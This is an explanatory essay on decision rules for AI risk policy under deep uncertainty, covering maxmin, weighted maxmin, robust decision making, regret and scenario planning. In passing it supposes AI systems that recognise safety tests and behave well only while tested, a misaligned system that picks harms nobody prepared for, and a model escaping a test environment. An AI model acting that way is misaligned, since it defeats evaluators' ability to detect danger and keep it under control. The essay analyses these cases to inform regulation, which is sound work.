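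The best-known decision rule for such a committee is maxmin expected utility, from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). For each option, the decision-maker calculates the expected utility under every probability in the set and keeps the lowest. They then choose the option whose lowest figure is highest:

value of an option = the minimum, over all p in the set, of its expected utility under p

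Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions will choose as though they followed the maxmin rule, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two gambles will like a mixture of them at least as much. The rule allows the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn, which no single probability can explain. But a government can't use the theorem to decide which probabilities belong in the set.

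Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that would bring $100 billion of benefits. Experts put the chance that it causes a $2 trillion disaster at between 1% and 7%. If the government blocks the release, nothing is gained or lost. In billions of dollars, the expected value of release is 100 − 2,000p, which is +80 at a 1% risk and −40 at 7%. (For simplicity, the example treats dollars as utility.)

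A weighted version of the rule, called α-maxmin, also considers the best case:

value = α × worst expected value + (1 − α) × best expected value

When α is 1, this is ordinary maxmin. When α is 0, only the best case counts.

| Rule | Value of release ($ billion) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with a 4% risk | +20 | Release |
| Maxmin | −40 | Block |
| Weighted, α = 1/2 | +20 | Release |
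| Weighted, α = 3/4 | −10 | Block |

The weighted rule recommends blocking the release whenever α is above two-thirds. Maxmin is cautious, but it doesn't forbid every action that could end in disaster, because it ranks actions by their worst *expected* value, not their worst outcome. If the experts' range were 1% to 4%, maxmin would recommend release too.

Both rules depend heavily on the ends of the range. If one more expert joins the panel and estimates 30%, the worst expected value falls from −$40 billion to −$500 billion, and release is the better choice under the weighted rule only if α is below about 14%. The same estimate would barely change an average across a hundred experts.

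### A rule for US cost-benefit analysis

When American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, they follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. In the 2003 version, the office tells agencies that can't estimate probabilities to present a range of plausible scenarios, along with any information about which is most likely. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Daniel Farber (2022) objects that the office doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. He fears that agencies will therefore push catastrophic risks, including runaway AI, to the margins of their analysis.

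The office issued a revised circular in November 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). Farber's criticism therefore applies again.

Farber recommends the weighted rule as an "α-precautionary principle". An official has to identify the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. In Farber's example, one model predicts $1 billion of expected harm from a decision, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. If we ignore risk aversion, an official with α at 0.5 would treat the harm as $5.5 billion, and one with α at 0.9 would treat it as $9.1 billion.

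He prefers this to a more general method that gives each model a numerical weight and penalises disagreement between models, because under deep uncertainty nobody knows the weights. His rule uses simple arithmetic, and elected or appointed officials make the value judgment openly instead of leaving it to technical experts. He doesn't think any one method is best for all cases, and he offers the rule as an aid to judgment.

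Maxmin can reject a safety regulation when its benefits are measured the way agencies usually measure them, as net benefits compared with doing nothing. Suppose a regulation costs $50 billion and would halve the damage from the $2 trillion disaster, and the risk is again between 1% and 7%. The net benefit is −$40 billion at a 1% risk and +$20 billion at 7%. Maxmin rejects the regulation because its worst case is a $40 billion loss, while doing nothing has a net benefit of zero at any risk.

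Maxmin accepts the rule when it is applied to total losses instead. Expected losses are between $20 billion and $140 billion without the rule and between $60 billion and $120 billion with it, so the rule improves the worst case. With a single probability, both calculations would give the same answer. An agency that wants maxmin to be precautionary has to apply it to total outcomes, and Farber's three questions don't make this clear.

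### Free information and consistent plans

A deeper objection is that people who follow maxmin sometimes expect to lose by looking at free information before a decision. It comes from Bayesians, who hold that a rational person should have one probability for each event and update it as evidence arrives. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, such a person never expects to lose this way.

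In a variation on the AI example, everyone agrees that the risk is 4%. Release is worth $20 billion, so release is the maxmin choice. Someone then offers the government a free safety test that half of such systems pass, but nobody knows which of two theories about the test is right. On the first, the risk is 1% after a pass and 7% after a fail. On the second, these figures are reversed, because dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well.

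Whatever the result, the range widens to 1% to 7%, which philosophers call *dilation*, and under maxmin the government should then block the release. A government that foresees this would rather not run the test, since it currently expects to gain $20 billion from the release. Its choices are also inconsistent over time, because before the test it prefers a plan to release the system whatever the result, but afterwards it wants to abandon that plan.

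A Bayesian who gives the first theory an 80% chance would use the test. The risk is 2.2% after a pass and 5.8% after a fail, so they release the system only if it passes. That policy is worth $28 billion on average, $8 billion more than releasing it without a test.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that most economists would consider consequences like these absurd, including sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. They conclude that it is a mistake to treat Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the apparent absurdities result from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the example, the government must weigh what it could learn from the test against its ability to stick to its plan. The test would do no harm if the government could bind itself in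 advance.

The government in the example avoids only partial information. If it could learn both the test result and which theory is right, it would release the system when the risk is 1% and block it when the risk is 7%. That is worth $40 billion on average under either theory, so even under maxmin the government would pay up to $20 billion for the complete answer. A promise to be consistent doesn't always remove the aversion to partial information. Li (2015) proved that decision-makers who are consistent over time avoid such information exactly when their preferences have a property closely related to ambiguity aversion.

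The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related problem in 2010. Suppose one policy gains $15 billion if AI progress is fast and loses $10 billion if it is slow, and a second policy does the reverse. Together they are certain to gain $5 billion. If nobody has any idea how fast progress will be, an agency that applies maxmin to each policy separately will reject both. It would adopt both if it evaluated them together, even under maxmin. Elga's original example used two bets on a coin of unknown bias, and he argued that every decision rule for imprecise probabilities would allow someone to refuse both. Other philosophers found a rule that doesn't, and Elga accepted the correction, though that rule has odd consequences in other cases.

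Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet may have rigged it. This explanation fits AI misuse fairly well. An attacker who looks for the weakest defence pushes the odds against the defender, so a Bayesian could also choose a probability near the top of the range. A Bayesian has less reason to do so for accidents, because nobody is choosing the worst moment for them to happen.

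Ranges can also be slow to respond to evidence. If a regulator starts with a range from 0% to 100% for the probability that a system is dangerous, no test result will narrow it, because one member of the imaginary committee is already certain that the system is safe and another is certain that it is dangerous. Suppose the range starts at 1% to 99%, and the system passes three independent tests, each of which a safe system is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. The top of the range falls to 9%. If the top had started at 99.9%, it would still be 50%. Dempster's rule can start from complete ignorance, since combining [0, 0, 1] with any other triplet gives the other triplet. A regulator who uses ranges has to exclude the extremes before seeing any evidence, and a seemingly trivial choice between 99% and 99.9% can decide whether the system is released.

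## Choosing policies that work across many futures

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's national risk register. The government was right to expect a pandemic, but its influenza plans did not anticipate that people could spread the disease without showing symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case to criticise "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those at the top.

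Robust decision making (RDM) starts from the policies instead of a forecast. Without first agreeing on probabilities, analysts test each policy against many possible futures to find the policies that perform acceptably in most of them. Like maxmin with a set of probabilities, RDM is meant for people who can't defend a single probability for each future. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000, and RAND uses it in planning for water, energy and coastal protection.

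### The procedure

Analysts begin by listing:

- the policies under consideration;
- the uncertainties, such as how fast a technology will improve;
- the models that calculate what each policy would do under given assumptions;
- the goals, with a way to measure success on each.

A computer then runs every policy through the models under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls this running the analysis backward. Analysts conventionally derive a plan from a best-estimate future, but in an RDM study they start with the plans and work out the conditions in which each would fail.

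Suppose a city tests a flood wall in 2,000 futures and it fails in 300 of them. If 270 of those failures combine a large rise in sea level with rapid building behind the wall, the planners have found its main weakness. They can then add a building limit to the plan and test it again. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* notes that analysts may need to revise the set of futures if the first set doesn't show how the policies differ.

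The last step is to choose signposts, which are measurements that indicate what kind of future is arriving, and a trigger value for each. For example, a city might agree to raise its sea wall once the sea has risen by 20 centimetres. An adaptive plan sets out such changes in advance, so planners needn't commit to the most expensive option immediately.

Analysts also need to define "acceptable". One option is a fixed threshold, such as no more than $1 billion of damage. Another is regret, the difference between a policy's loss and the loss from the best available policy in the same future. A policy that loses $5 billion in a future where every policy loses at least $5 billion has zero regret.

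### A carbon tax in 1,611 futures

In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used RDM to ask whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-efficient technology. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, according to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022). Their model simulated many separate energy users, whose decisions changed the economy, which in turn affected their later decisions.

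Some inputs were well known, such as the preindustrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million), but for others the evidence gave only a range. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 plausible futures to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five uncertainties that mattered most to the choice of policy and compared the policies' regret as those five varied.

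They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies offered large increasing returns as their use grew or people learned about them by adopting them.

Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only at this point, to map which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from the textbook assumptions about learning and returns. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. A minister could use this map without precise probabilities, by judging which side of the boundary between the policies they were likely to fall on.

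The completed study's result comes from a model, and nobody can yet check the long-run advice. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM has no long-run track record, because the policies it is used for take decades to play out. Existing evaluations instead cover how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that the claim that RDM improves decisions "must be empirically tested".

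### Three policies in three futures

The choice of decision rule can determine which policy is chosen, as in this invented example. The numbers are losses on an arbitrary scale where 100 is the worst.

| Policy | Benign future | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Staged safeguards | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Long pause | 30 | 35 | 20 |

Suppose an analyst gives the three futures probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The expected losses are:

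- no action: (0.90 × 0) + (0.08 × 40) + (0.02 × 100) = 5.2
- staged safeguards: (0.90 × 10) + (0.08 × 15) + (0.02 × 45) = 11.1
- long pause: (0.90 × 30) + (0.08 × 35) + (0.02 × 20) = 30.2

Taking no action has the lowest expected loss. A policy's regret in each future is its loss minus the smallest loss in that column, which is 0 in the benign future, 15 under misuse and 20 under loss of control.

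| Policy | Regret: benign | Regret: misuse | Regret: loss of control | Largest regret | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 25 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Staged safeguards | 10 | 0 | 25 | **25** | 45 |
| Long pause | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 | **35** |

Staged safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, and the long pause has the smallest worst loss. So three reasonable people who agree on every figure in the first table could choose three different policies.

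Minimising expected loss requires trusting the weights and accepting that a 2% chance of losing 100 is no worse than a certain loss of 2. Minimising the largest regret requires no weights, but it assumes that a loss matters only to the extent that another policy on the list would have avoided it. Minimising the worst loss also requires no weights, but it assumes that each policy should be judged only by its worst future, however unlikely, so it ignores the pause's loss of 30 in the benign future.

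After picking a rule, RDM analysts would also work out how far the weights have to move before the choice changes. If misuse stays four times as likely as loss of control, staged safeguards have a lower expected loss than no action once the combined probability of these two futures is above about 24%, compared with the 10% assumed here. The pause beats staged safeguards only if the probability of loss of control alone is above 44%. People who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree on whether they are above or below these thresholds.

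The analysts would also vary the losses, which are as uncertain as the weights. If staged safeguards lose more than 50 under loss of control, instead of 45, their largest regret exceeds 30 and the pause becomes the choice under that rule. An RDM study would report this as a condition in which the safeguards fail. The next step would be to look for a version of the safeguards that loses less in that scenario.

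### The first uses on AI policy

Judging by three recent publications, work on AI policy has borrowed RDM's ideas but not yet its simulations. Lempert (2025) makes a general case for the approach in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, an essay on how experts should inform policy. He argues that when experts and officials are both sure to be surprised, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. He recommends using several models, learning along the way, and involving the public in the search for robust solutions. He doesn't test AI policies in a model.

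*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) recommends robust decision making (RDM) to address a gap in AI companies' safety policies. These policies concentrate on preventing disasters, and their triggers lead mainly to action inside each company. If prevention fails, the companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments may have to discuss what to do for the first time during a crisis.

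Mengesha proposes a public register of scenarios. Each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit, and the authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Mengesha did not model the proposal, and he acknowledges that organisations could file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out.

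Mengesha and colleagues went further in August 2026 by trying out part of a method. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. They then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as cutting off a dangerous model's computing power.

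For each pair of scenario and capability, a rater answers three questions. Would the capability help? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. For example, it can count the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing much harm, or only those in which the capability is decisive.

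In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Most rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If that result holds up, a government could start on these two before deciding how cautious to be. The rule that counted only decisive capabilities gave a different order, with mobilising institutions qualifying in just 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%.

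Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative, which is right with so few raters. The pilot also didn't use a simulation. A rating of "effective" records what a team member thinks would happen, whereas Robalino and Lempert's model calculated the effects of a tax from stated assumptions about energy users. Nobody has equally developed equations for how a pause affects the chance of losing control of an AI system. Analysts could still build several rough models and test policies in all of them, but the results would be only as reliable as the assumptions those models share.

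### Futures nobody has listed

Testing policies against more futures doesn't help if they all leave out the same danger. Suppose we add a fourth future to the table, in which a rival country ignores the pause and gains a dangerous lead. In that future, taking no action loses 20, staged safeguards lose 25 and the pause loses 70. The pause's worst loss rises from 35 to 70, so under the same rule, the best choice is now staged safeguards, whose worst loss is still 45.

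*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding such futures by pairing invented stories of catastrophe with estimates from insurance underwriters. It divides possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those no one has imagined. The aim is to imagine disasters in the third group before they happen.

Part of this already happens for terrorism. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate what they would have to pay if a car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a wind from the south-west. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets insurers work out which of their policies it would affect.

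In the proposed version for AI, one group writes a detailed story and a separate group estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The first group publishes both, then writes another story. The stories should include points where someone could have prevented the disaster, because those suggest precautions. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A company that detected the first request could alert the authorities before the attacker reached a laboratory.

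Suppose the underwriters expect a certain AI-assisted attack once in 500 years, with $50 billion of damage. That adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise and has only a probability π of thinking of the attack anyway. If λ is the yearly frequency and ξ the average damage, the analyst's error is:

error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

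With π at 0.3, the analyst's estimate is $70 million a year too low on average.

This formula measures the error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true frequency. If the underwriters exaggerate the frequency tenfold, the analyst who ignored the story looks ten times as wrong. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the underwriters to be independent of the storytellers and free to judge a frightening story nearly impossible. That could reduce panic as well as complacency, though they concede that anxious underwriters might have the opposite effect.

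The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because it asked insurers about losses but not probability. Underwriters who estimate the frequency of an unprecedented AI attack will have as little data as any other expert panel. Carpenter and colleagues developed the idea mathematically but did not test it with underwriters.

The process also cannot measure what remains unimagined, the category that Kaplan and Garrick called "other". Carpenter and colleagues warn that practice at inventing disasters may even make people overconfident that they have thought of everything. Adversaries make this worse, because criminals could learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions that people have prepared for and choose one they haven't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret from such systems, but this would make it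 harder for researchers to share and criticise them.

### Do the chosen futures act as probabilities?

Critics suspect that RDM only hides the probabilities it is meant to do without. Suppose a loss of 20 or less is acceptable. In the original table, staged safeguards are acceptable in two futures out of three, and the other policies in one each. If an analyst replaces the single loss-of-control future with three versions that have the same losses, the pause becomes acceptable in three futures out of five and staged safeguards in only two. Nothing about the world has changed, but the analyst has in effect raised the weight on loss of control from one third to three fifths.

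Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to an early paper on robustness from 1972, which acknowledged that counting acceptable outcomes is equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and maximising the chance of an acceptable one. Planners have made this mistake in practice. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

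Duplicate futures don't affect the rules based on largest regret and worst loss, since three copies of a future have the same maximum as one. But these rules are very sensitive to whether the list includes an extreme future, as in the rival country example, and leaving any future out amounts to assuming its probability is zero.

Mengesha and colleagues reply that bias is easier to correct when analysts declare how they chose the futures, so they include a future for every combination of a few stated features. They admit that the mix of futures in their library still acts as a set of weights. Adding explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid.

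A better reply is that analysts don't need to count futures. The carbon study's main result was a set of conditions under which one policy beat another, and those conditions stay the same however many times the computer samples them. The reader then decides how likely the conditions are. This postpones most judgments about probability until people can see which ones affect the choice, though somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

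### Regret and an option nobody would choose

One problem with regret is that adding a policy to the table can change the regret of all the others. Suppose the original table also included a permanent ban on advanced AI, with losses of 90 in the benign future, 60 under misuse and 5 under loss of control. Almost nobody would choose the ban, but it would be the best policy under loss of control, so every other policy's regret in that column would rise by 15.

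| Policy | Largest regret without the ban | Largest regret with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 80 | 95 |
| Staged safeguards | **25** | 40 |
| Long pause | 30 | **30** |
| Permanent ban | not on the list | 90 |

The choice switches from staged safeguards to the pause, although the losses from both are the same as before. This violates Chernoff's condition, under which if you would choose the pause from four policies, you should still choose it after one of the other three is removed. The University of Washington's *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* includes an exercise in constructing a case like this one. A lobbyist who wanted a pause could exploit the switch by proposing a ban that they expect to be rejected.

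Defenders of regret can answer that the ban adds information, because it shows that people could have avoided most of the loss from staged safeguards in the worst future. That is a fair point if a ban is possible. If it isn't, the analyst should leave it off the list, and the argument moves to which policies are feasible. (An option that is worse than some existing policy in every future can't cause the problem, because it never sets the standard for regret.)

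The simplest solution is to judge policies by fixed thresholds, because whether staged safeguards keep the loss below 20 doesn't depend on which other policies are being compared. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining a satisfactory result by regret. They compare robust choice to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. In this comparison, futures correspond to voters and policies to candidates. A government then has to defend its choice of threshold, which also affects which policies are acceptable. If the limit is 40 instead of 20, the pause is the only one of the three original policies that is acceptable in every future.

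### Signposts and irreversible harm

An adaptive plan might begin with staged safeguards and switch to a pause when a signpost gives warning. Suppose that under loss of control the warning comes in time with probability *d*, and the loss is then 25 instead of 45. In the benign future there is a 10% chance of a false alarm, which raises the loss from 10 to 30. With *d* at 0.8, the average losses are:

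- benign future: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 30) = 12
- misuse: 15, as before
- loss of control: (0.8 × 25) + (0.2 × 45) = 29

The largest regret falls from 25 to 12. The worst average loss is 29, lower than the pause's 35. With the original weights, though, the expected loss rises from 11.1 to about 12.6, because the benign future is so likely that false alarms add more loss than the warnings prevent.

This plan depends on a warning. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, *d* is zero and the plan's flexibility brings no benefit, only losses from false alarms. Unlike city planners, who can raise a flood wall after a bad storm, policymakers could not revise AI policy after extinction. Mengesha makes a milder version of this objection. The regimes for nuclear safety and pandemics improved over decades by learning from failures, and he thinks this may be unacceptable or impossible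 for AI, where harm could be more severe and leave less time to respond.

Planners can reply that signposts should measure earlier events, such as a model passing a test of dangerous capability or escaping from a test environment. The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks already work this way. These thresholds help only if the company acts when a model crosses one, and Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's latest policy makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures too. The framework that Mengesha and colleagues propose identifies what a government should be able to do but sets no triggers for when to invest in those abilities.

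A warning is also useless to a government that can't respond. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any, and the raters thought governments could seldom improvise most of the 13 in time. If each of the 12 has an independent 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 are ready is only 54%. In the example, the adaptive plan's worst loss is lower than the pause's only when *d* is above 50%, so even a perfect signpost would barely give the adaptive plan the advantage. If each capability has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance of having all 12 falls to 28%, and a government that wanted to limit its worst loss would do better to pause from the start.
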